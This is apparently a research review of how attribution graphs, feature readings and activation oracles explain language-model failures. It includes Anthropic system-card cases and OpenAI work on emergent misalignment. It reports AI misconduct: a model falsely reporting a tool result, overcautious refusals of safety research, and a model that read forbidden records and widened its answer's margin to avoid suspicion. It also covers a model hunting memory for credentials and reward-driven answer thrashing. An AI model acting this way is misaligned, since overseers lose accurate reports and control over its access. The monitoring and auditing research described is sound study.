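Their comparison of attribution methods describes what appears to be the same case differently. AttnLRP looks better than a plain gradient there because it gives high importance to "not allowed" and "commas", whereas the gradient highlights "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Both descriptions could be true if "commas" had a large positive score in the small model, but then the word would have had the wrong effect rather than too little. For example, the model might have become more likely to write a comma because the prompt mentioned commas. Deleting the whole instruction and checking whether the comma became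 less probable would distinguish these explanations.

Larger models don't seem to have this problem. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o always obeyed a ban on commas when that was the only instruction, although it produced a specified number of characters only 62% of the time.

### Too little weight and too much

Tan and colleagues sorted the failures they could explain into three groups: relevant words with too little weight, irrelevant words with too much, and both at once. Too little weight on relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Of 20 IFEval cases, 70% showed this pattern, 5% had too much weight on irrelevant words, and 25% had both.

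A coding problem shows the opposite fault. The function had to return the even digits between two numbers, *a* and *b*, regardless of which was larger. The model began a loop with `range(a`, which returns nothing if *a* is larger. It should have started from the smaller number with `range(min`. The token "(a" in the function's first line had a high score, so the model was probably copying a familiar sequence. In Qwen3-8B, the same token contributed much less.

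For IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the highlighted words alone explained most of the usable cases. When they didn't, a graph sometimes helped. In one case, the model had to repeat a request word for word and then give two product names in double angle brackets. It repeated the request correctly but wrote "First" instead of opening the brackets, with a logit gap of 5.25. The brackets and the word "First" in the prompt had large scores in opposite directions, so the highlights didn't explain why the model wrote "First". In the graph, the two grew at similar rates until layer 16, where the brackets pulled ahead. "First" then gained at layers 18, 20 and 23, while the brackets gained only at layers 22 and 24.

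This account identifies where the balance shifted but doesn't explain why. Each node in these graphs represents the model's entire internal state at one token and layer, so the graphs don't show what "First" contributed at layer 18. Tan and colleagues also didn't test whether switching off those layers changed the answer, as Zhou and colleagues did for negation.

The method did worst on MATH, where many failures remained unexplained even with a graph. In one failure, the model had correctly written that 1.0175<sup>20</sup> is about 1.4, but chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The prompt contains all the relevant numbers, and the model may have weighted them correctly but still miscalculated. Tan and colleagues think that explaining such errors would require tracing individual neurons.

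In another MATH case, the marker at the start of the text received most of the relevance, and the reasoning received very little. The highlights could not have shown this, because the researchers leave such markers out. They do so because the markers' scores are often so large that they would make the words' scores hard to see.

### Agreement between annotators

Two people decided whether each attribution explained a failure and which pattern it showed. Before they discussed their criteria, they often disagreed.

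| Decision | Benchmark | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the highlights or the graph explain the failure? | IFEval | 71.4% of 21 | |
| | MATH | 50.0% of 16 | |
| | EvalPlus | 47.4% of 19 | 88.2% of 34 |
| Which pattern did it show? | IFEval | 38.9% of 18 | |
| | MATH | 40.0% of 5 | |
| | EvalPlus | 58.3% of 12 | 83.3% of 24 |

With three patterns to choose from, 38.9% is close to guessing. Two people assigning patterns at random in the final IFEval proportions would agree 0.70² + 0.05² + 0.25² ≈ 56% of the time. The discussion clearly helped on EvalPlus, but the study gives no later figures for the other benchmarks. The discussion may also have taught the annotators a shared convention without making their explanations more accurate. A developer who saw the same highlights but missed the discussion might well reach different conclusions.

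Sorting the graphs automatically didn't work either. The researchers grouped 23 graphs by how relevance built up over the layers, then compared the result with a grouping by where the relevance came from. The two groupings had essentially nothing in common.

### Masking two words

An attribution method can be tested without relying on anyone's judgement by masking the words it scores highest and seeing whether the error disappears. Tan and colleagues did this for 60 failures with three methods, masking one word after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

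| Method | Average tokens masked | Errors removed | Share of total score on the top ten words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% | 52% |
| CP-LRP, an earlier version of LRP | 2.0 | 100% | 51% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% | 44% |

An error counts as removed if the model's top choice changes to any other token, even another wrong one. The study also did not mask random words for comparison, so it is unclear how impressive 1.7 is. For example, when the model is about to write a comma after "halls", masking "halls" could change its choice even if that word doesn't explain why the model failed to follow the instruction.

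The comparison with the gradient may not be fair. The study cites the version that uses the gradient's length, which can't separate words that favour the wrong token from words that oppose it. Masking an opposing word would strengthen the error. The comparison left out occlusion and integrated gradients, which do make this distinction. The two versions of LRP performed about equally well, and Tan and colleagues accept that either would do. They suggest using the scores to decide which part of a prompt to reword. This seems reasonable, because the developer will find out at once whether the new wording works.

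### Do larger models improve for the right reasons?

Tan and colleagues also gave the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B to the versions with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The larger models mostly preferred the right token. The attribution scores also shifted against the wrong token in the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far, but hardly changed in cases that the larger models still got wrong. The researchers take this as evidence that larger models make "genuine improvements" instead of exploiting a spurious cue.

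Much of this shift would occur whatever the reason for the improvement, because complete attributions add up to the logit gap. If the gap goes from 2 to −2, the scores must fall by 4 in total, and their total stays the same if the gap does. AttnLRP is only approximately complete, but close enough that scores will generally fall when an error is corrected. Evidence for the claim would have to come from where the scores fell. A drop only on the instruction would have supported it fairly well, but the scores fell everywhere.

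The choice of cases has a similar effect, because the 0.6B model strongly preferred a wrong token in every case. Some of those preferences were probably flukes of that particular model, so another model would on average look better on the same cases even if it made just as many mistakes overall. This regression to the mean may also explain part of a second result. Tan and colleagues collected errors from Olmo-3-7B-Think after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and followed them through later stages of training. The scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, immediately after the checkpoint used to select the errors.

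A better score on the right word doesn't rule out a shortcut either. If the 4B model avoided commas whenever "commas" appeared in the request, the word would have a strongly negative score, just as it would if the model had understood the instruction. The same would be true if the model had learned from many similar training prompts that they call for text without commas.

Two controls would do much to settle the matter. To measure regression to the mean, the researchers could collect prompts that the 4B model got wrong and give them to the 0.6B model. If scores also improved with the smaller model, selection would explain at least part of the original shift. To test for a shortcut, they could change "You are not allowed to use any commas" to "You are allowed to use commas". A model that follows the instruction should then use commas again, and the instruction's score should change too. If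 the model still avoided commas, its answer alone would show that it was overstable.

The trend is also less regular in individual cases. For one MATH error the study examines in detail, the average relevance was 0.69 in the 0.6B model, −1.29 in the 1.7B model, 0.17 in the 4B model, and −0.04 in the 8B model.

### From explaining errors to predicting them

The token-pair procedure can't detect failures, because it needs an answer already marked wrong and a correct alternative. Attribution graphs might still help with detection if the graphs of wrong answers differ consistently from those of right answers. A classifier could then learn the difference from answers already marked right or wrong and apply it to new ones.

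Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems in written steps and built a graph of learned features for each step. They reduced each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely the graph was connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, used the same approach to find faulty lines in code written by Gemma-2-2B.

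Both studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect predictor gives 100%. The last column gives the best result from simpler methods, which used the model's output probabilities or its raw internal states.

| Study | Steps to check | AUROC from graphs | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
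| Zhao and colleagues | Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| | True-or-false logic | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| | School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 70.2% | 62.6% |
| He and colleagues | Python | 79.9% | 51.4% |
| | Java | 68.1% | 57.5% |
| | C++ | 72.2% | 59.1% |

The graphs clearly contain some information about errors, but errors are rare, so even a classifier with a good AUROC can raise many false alarms. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and to catch 95% of them, the classifier also had to flag 37% of the correct steps. In 1,000 steps, it would catch about 11 of the 12 errors and raise about 366 false alarms. On GSM8K, where 6.6% of steps were wrong, it would catch 63 of 66 errors in 1,000 steps and raise about 740 false alarms. The method works best on arithmetic, where a calculator can check each step directly.

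The classifier transferred poorly from one kind of problem to another. When trained on arithmetic, it had an AUROC of 57.0% on GSM8K, lower than the best simpler method. When trained on GSM8K, it scored 45.8% on logic, slightly worse than guessing. Transfer between programming languages was also poor, with He and colleagues reporting values from 53% to 62%. Training on all three kinds of problem together restored most of the performance, with 90.5% on arithmetic and 70.6% on GSM8K. A developer would therefore need labelled errors of each kind in advance, and the classifier would probably miss a kind of failure that nobody had anticipated.

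A developer can use the graph of a flagged step to try to correct the error. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature linked to multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues switched this feature off, the model added first and got the right answer, 147. They report only one other successful correction of this kind, so we don't know how often it would work. They say the method takes too much computation for routine checking.

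### Are the graphs needed?

The graph's shape contributed least to the arithmetic result. Removing the measures of shape lowered AUROC from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the measures of how active and influential the features were lowered it to 88.3%. Simpler readings of the model's internal state might therefore do nearly as well.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained small probes on Gemma 2 2B's internal state at the equals sign of three-digit additions, just before the model wrote its answer. The probes predicted whether the first digit would be right with over 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The same probes were over 80% accurate on written solutions to GSM8K problems that needed only addition. When the researchers asked the model to redo the steps the probes flagged, it corrected up to 11% of its wrong steps without introducing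 errors into the right ones.

In Zhao and colleagues' study, by contrast, similar probes had an AUROC of only 54% on arithmetic. Those probes read an average over all the tokens in a step, which may have blurred the signal, and the arithmetic problems mixed addition, subtraction and multiplication. The two results aren't directly comparable, and it is still unclear whether graphs would beat a probe that reads the right token.

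Graphs have had moderate success with other kinds of error. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3 8B answering questions from retrieved documents. Information passed through longer chains and came from more places in the graphs of correct answers than in those of incorrect ones. A classifier trained on the graphs was on average 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was right, which is a fairly weak baseline. The researchers also increased attention among the question's words and reduced attention to the documents in the early layers, and strengthened the question's influence in later layers. This raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6% on questions with a mix of useful and distracting documents.

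In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), measures of graph structure predicted made-up content with an AUROC of 68%. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) used attention-based attribution to find unsupported sentences in clinical summaries. Its AUROC was 76.7%, against 76.4% for measuring how similar each passage was to the source text. To build a detector, *HalluSAE* (2026) scores 131,072 internal features by how much they favour the wrong token over the right one, and keeps the top 100. The right answers are needed only to choose the features.

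Any classifier trained on internal signals may learn something other than correctness. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format explained the entire result. An error predictor could similarly learn that models tend to get long problems wrong. Llama's accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 94.8% with three operations to 52.8% with ten. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by testing problems with five, seven and ten operations separately, and the graphs kept their advantage.

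A more general control is a classifier that uses only the text. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) included one based on BERT and found that Llama-3.1-8B's internal states were a better predictor than the text of whether its reasoning would succeed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compared its probes with predictions based on the prompt's words and on prompt length alone. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor He and colleagues made such a comparison, so the problem's text might be enough to predict some of what their graphs predict.

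## Investigations inside models at Anthropic and OpenAI

A classifier that predicts errors from attribution graphs needs many answers already marked right or wrong, but a company about to release a model may have only one strange conversation and not know what caused it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks published at release, describes several investigations that began this way, two of which used attribution. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's leading model when it came out in February 2026, so these cases involve a frontier model, unlike most of the evidence so far.

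### Four tools, one of them attribution

Anthropic's researchers mainly combined four tools:

- **Feature readings** show which sparse-autoencoder features are active at each token. The researchers took them from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
- **Attribution graphs** estimate how features influenced one another and the answer.
- **Activation oracles** describe an internal state in words. Anthropic fine-tuned an early version of Opus 4.6 to take the model's internal state at one token as input and write 256 tokens about it.
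- **Sampled user replies** come from letting the model continue a conversation as the user, which suggests how it would expect a person to react.

One demonstration of the oracle used the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." At the line break, the oracle's description mentioned a rabbit, although the word had not appeared in the text. The model had apparently prepared a rhyme before starting the second line.

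Of these tools, only the attribution graph is an attribution method. A feature reading or an oracle's description may show that the model's state contains some information, but not that the information affected the answer. For example, probes could often find the right count in the small models that miscounted letters.

### The tool that returned 492

Anthropic found the first case through an automated audit, in which another Claude model puts the new model into invented situations and scores its behaviour. Opus 4.6 had to solve a maths problem using a tool. The right answer was 491, but the tool returned 492, and Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491.

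The user got the right number but a false report, which could hide a broken tool in real work. When the researchers first looked at the features, they found some related to bugs and deception, so they investigated whether the model was misrepresenting the result on purpose.

Anthropic computed an attribution graph for the model's answer and found two competing influences. Attention to the tool's result carried an "ends in 92" feature, which favoured the wrong number. But the model had already computed the answer while processing the question, before it called the tool, and an "ends in 91" feature was active at that point. When the model wrote its reply, attention to this earlier computation outweighed attention to the tool's result. Anthropic concluded that this, rather than intentional deception, explained the model's answer.

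However, features related to deception and mistakes became active after the model had written 491. On the token after the number, the oracle wrote, "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Sampled user replies included "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model took the number from its earlier computation and only then registered that its report was misleading.

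The order of events supports the first half of this account, because a feature that becomes active only after "491" can't have caused it. But such a feature can affect later words, and the model didn't correct itself. The graph explains why the model chose that number, but explaining why the false report stayed in the reply would take another graph, for the words that followed.

The explanation also predicts that the model should report the tool's wrong result when a problem is too hard to solve while reading it, because the model would have no earlier answer to draw on. This would be easy to test, but the system card describes no such test, nor one in which the researchers switched off the "ends in 91" feature.

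Anthropic doesn't report having stopped the model from falsifying results when a tool fails or returns something unexpected. Its summary of the released model still lists this behavior.

### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and customers who tried them before release reported the same problem. In one example, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 AM while "Mom" slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The researchers studied this with an activation oracle and feature readings, and did not use attribution methods.

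At the word "next", before "vodka" appears, the oracle wrote that "the text opens with Russian". A feature associated with Russia activated at the same word. At "sitting", the oracle described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian.

The researchers then applied the oracle to every token in five conversations where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the descriptions for keywords. The language of the reply appeared in them long before the reply began, and more often than other languages. The model therefore seems to have guessed the user's native language from the prompt, rather than slipping into another language while writing.

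But the model switched away from English in all five conversations, so we don't know how often it makes such a guess and still answers in English. The readings also don't show which words led to the guess. Contrastive attribution would suit that question well, because the researchers could attribute the logit gap between the first Russian word and a likely English one to the words of the prompt. The system card doesn't mention any fix that came from the readings.

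### Answer thrashing

Anthropic also found a problem it calls answer thrashing when it reviewed training transcripts. The model switches back and forth between two answers in its reasoning, often with signs of distress, and may give the one it has just worked out to be wrong. Opus 4.5 had done this too.

In the published example, the model had to find the area *S* of a triangle and reached

−½*S* = −12

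so *S* = 24. It calculated 24 repeatedly but kept writing 48. "I keep writing 48 by accident," it noted, and later blamed a demon. Its final answer was 48. The answer key used in training was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48.

An attribution graph traced the answer "48" to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem, before it had calculated anything. An activation oracle applied at a token in the problem statement produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48". Both results support Anthropic's view that the model had memorised the wrong answer. As in the tool episode, the model favoured an answer that was available while it read the question over information that arrived later, but here the early answer was wrong.

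The graph helps rule out an ordinary calculation mistake. It was less necessary for finding the cause, since checking the answer key would have revealed the error, and Anthropic says thrashing often occurred on problems with wrong keys. Correcting the keys is the obvious remedy, but the system card doesn't report whether Anthropic did so.

Feature readings alone would not have identified thrashing, because a feature for panic and anxiety was active during these episodes but also in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Excluding spurious activations, Anthropic estimates that the feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes. The company did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use, so testing the finished model on everyday tasks would probably have missed it.

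### How the problems came to light

| Behaviour | How it came to light | Tools used to study it | Fix credited to the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported tool result | Automated behavioural audit | Attribution graph, features, oracle, sampled user replies | None reported |
| Reply in the wrong language | Unclear, but pilot customers reported it | Oracle, features | None reported |
| Answer thrashing | Review of training transcripts | Attribution graph, oracle, features | None reported |
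| Refusing to help with safety research | Outside testers | Features, oracle | None reported |

In the last case, the UK AI Security Institute had told Anthropic that earlier Claude models refused some of its research requests. Opus 4.6 refused 14% of a set of such requests, compared with around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models. In one refusal, the user wanted to disguise test prompts so that a model couldn't tell it was being tested. Features for harmful and deceptive requests became active while Opus 4.6 was still reading the prompt. The researchers had worried that its stated reason, that the work would undermine safety tests, was a cover story, but they saw no new features for concealment or false excuses become active where it gave that reason. This suggests that the model misjudged the request, but Anthropic doesn't say that the feature readings helped lower the refusal rate.

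Another investigation concerned an early version of Opus 4.6. When asked about animal welfare in a particular format, it sometimes referred to instructions from "Jones Foods" that were not in the prompt. Jones Foods is a fictional company from a 2024 study in which Anthropic had taken part. The released model no longer mentioned the company in Anthropic's test, so anyone relying on a behavioural test would have concluded that the problem was solved. But the oracle, an internal tool, still produced descriptions of the same prompt that referred to Jones Foods and to December 2024, when the study came out. This shows that the model still had the association, but not that the association affects its behaviour.

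Anthropic chose which investigations to publish and doesn't say how many were unsuccessful. The published cases show that an attribution graph can give a plausible account of a failure in a frontier model, but not how often it does. By contrast, Tan and colleagues counted the benchmark failures their method couldn't handle, which were about four fifths of the total.

### OpenAI's pairs of answers

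The OpenAI study by Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoids relying on single conversations. They took prompts to which a model sometimes gave an acceptable answer and sometimes an unwanted one, and looked for the features that made the difference. They started from the first-order estimate δ of how much a feature at one token favoured a given answer. A feature's overall score is

Δ<sub>i</sub> = average of [δ<sub>i,t</sub>(unwanted answer) − δ<sub>i,t</sub>(acceptable answer)]

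over all the tokens *t* of the prompt and all the pairs of answers. Averaging reduces noise from the wording of any one prompt, and it is possible because the same features occur in every prompt. Input attribution has no equivalent, since a word in one prompt may not occur in the next.

Both answers follow the same prompt, so a feature's activity at each prompt token is the same for both, and only the slopes of the loss differ. Suppose a feature is 3 units more active than average at some token. If strengthening it by one unit would lower the loss on the unwanted answer by 0.2 and raise the loss on the acceptable answer by 0.1, δ is 0.6 for the unwanted answer and −0.3 for the acceptable one, a difference of 0.9.

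Because the average covers only the prompt, a feature that becomes active only while the model writes its answer gets a score near zero. The method would therefore miss features like those that appeared after "491".

The study covered two faults. The first model had been trained on inaccurate health advice and then begun to misbehave more broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers collected 35 pairs of answers from the first model and 148 from the second. For each model, they selected the 100 highest-scoring features.

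To test these features, the researchers weakened each one in the faulty model and strengthened it in a separate model without the fault. GPT-5 graded the new answers. They tested 100 features chosen by an older method in the same way. That method picks the features whose activity differs most between the faulty model and the normal one. For both faults, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. Many of the effects were outside the usual range for randomly chosen features.

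This is better evidence than most attribution studies provide, because it includes interventions and a random control. But the two ways of choosing features differ in more than the use of gradients. Attribution compared good and bad answers from one model, while the older method compared two models, so some of attribution's advantage may come from having examples of the fault. A closer comparison would rank features by how much their activity differs between the two answers in each pair. Attribution does have a practical advantage because it can choose features using only the faulty model, while the older method also needs a similar model without the fault.

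### One feature behind both faults

The same feature had the highest score for both faults. It favours words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and long political arguments activate it most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Strengthening it in a normal model increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and unwanted endorsement of users' beliefs by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

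These figures show that the feature can produce both faults, but not how much it contributed to them in the faulty models. Any model pushed towards inflammatory language might get bad grades, even if its original problem had a different cause. Weakening a feature in the faulty models is a more relevant test, and this reduced the faults for many of the selected features. The study presents steering as a way to check causes, not as a repair.

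Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler fault in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer. They found that features for detecting harm combined with a refusal feature to reduce attention to the correct option. Weakening the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

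The 48.1% score is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, which fits a model that can no longer pick out the right one. A model that always hid the right answer by choosing the other option would score 0%, but one that deliberately reversed half of its answers would also score about 50%. The researchers present these results as preliminary, and, as in the OpenAI study, they already knew about the fault when they began.

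### From explaining answers to monitoring training

Anthropic changed its tools within two months. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it gave only to selected partners in April, doesn't list attribution graphs among its recurring methods. Anthropic still used a simpler form of attribution, based on gradients, which sometimes helped identify the features that affected an output. It relied mostly on feature readings and activation oracles, now called activation verbalizers.

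The main addition was large-scale monitoring. Anthropic chose features related to deception, cheating, distress and other concerns, and regularly checked their activity in samples of training transcripts. The system flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activity in it was in the top 1% of a reference set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded the harmless groups, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying ones.

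This process could detect problems that nobody had thought to test for, but only if they involved concepts on the chosen list. In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for doing so because of a bug in the training task. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. Rewarding such a workaround might teach a model to ignore restrictions. Anthropic says it sometimes corrected training problems that the monitoring had revealed. This is the clearest link in either system card between an internal tool and a fix, but the tool read feature activations and did not use attribution.

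Reading a model's internal features doesn't always reveal much beyond what the model writes. For example, an early version of Mythos Preview was not supposed to read certain database records, but its search was too broad and returned the answer to its task. It submitted that answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were active, but anyone who read this reasoning would already have known it was doing both. It was more useful to learn that no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it saw the answer by accident.

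A feature's name can also be a poor guide to its effect. In another episode, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model search less, because it more often stopped and refused. Weakening the feature did too, because the model did the task by ordinary means and never considered the search. If strengthening and weakening a feature both make a behaviour rarer, the slope at the model's normal state may be close to zero. First-order attribution could then give a low score to a feature that strongly affects the behaviour.

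Anthropic also investigated how training had changed the model's tendency to take such actions. The researchers had difficulty linking the changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect could change during training. Searching the training data for phrases and commands from the unwanted behaviour sometimes worked better, since it led to examples where training had directly rewarded similar actions. Those examples may be more useful for fixing a model than a map of its features.

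*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) confirms the change of direction at Anthropic. The team's main aim used to be a full account of how models work, built up from their components. By December 2026, it was concentrating on monitoring models for misbehaviour that they don't put into words and on tracing the causes of incidents. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also turned to practical problems a year earlier.

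The mathematics of attribution is still used, but for a different purpose. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that averages gradients over many tokens to list the concepts represented in a model's middle layers. The new version computes the gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation and discards groups of tokens that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The lens shows what a state contains, as an oracle does, and doesn't divide responsibility for a particular answer.

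### Can the descriptions be trusted?

Anthropic published the method behind its oracles in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train two copies of a model together. One copy describes an internal state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the state accurately, so it needs no examples of correct descriptions.

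*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that this test doesn't penalise false additions. If a description says the user is a Russian speaker from Kazan and the second copy ignores the city, the description gets the same score whether or not the model's state contains anything about Kazan. More data or a larger model would not fix this weakness, because it comes from what the training rewards.

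Anthropic accepts that the descriptions can contain invented details. It treats a concept as real if it recurs, especially at several tokens. This rule is sensible for the language-switching cases but helps less with a quotation from a single token, like the one after "491". Anthropic also compared two measures of whether Mythos Preview internally represented that it was being tested, one based on descriptions and the other on a probe. The results were only weakly correlated.

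In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on tasks closer to an investigator's work, such as noticing that a hint had misled a model or that a model had made something up without saying so. Performance improved on every task early in training, but longer training made it worse on some. A developer therefore can't assume that further training will make the descriptions more useful for finding faults.

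Investigators also have to choose which tokens to examine, because describing every one takes a lot of computation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) compared ways of choosing them, using 4.7 million descriptions from conversations involving concealment or hidden malicious instructions. A program that used only the structure of the chat usually chose better tokens than methods that used signals from the model's computation. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of the tokens was nearly as likely to reveal the threat as describing all of them.

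### Audits with a hidden fault

In a blind audit, one group gives a model a fault and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. If some auditors can use tools that inspect the model's internals and others can only test its behaviour, the audit measures how much the tools help. It also counts unsuccessful investigations, which a collection of selected cases leaves out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's internal states outperformed the baselines, and they could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is better evidence of practical value than the published investigations of Opus 4.6. But as in tests with planted shortcuts, a fault that researchers create on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. The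 experiment also tested verbal descriptions rather than attribution, which would need its own audit.

Outsiders can repeat such audits only on open-weight models, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released code and trained describers. Without the weights of Opus 4.6, outsiders can't recompute the graph for 491 or look for a different explanation of it. They can give a model a tool that returns wrong answers and check what the model tells the user. This tests whether the failure still occurs, but not whether Anthropic explained it correctly.
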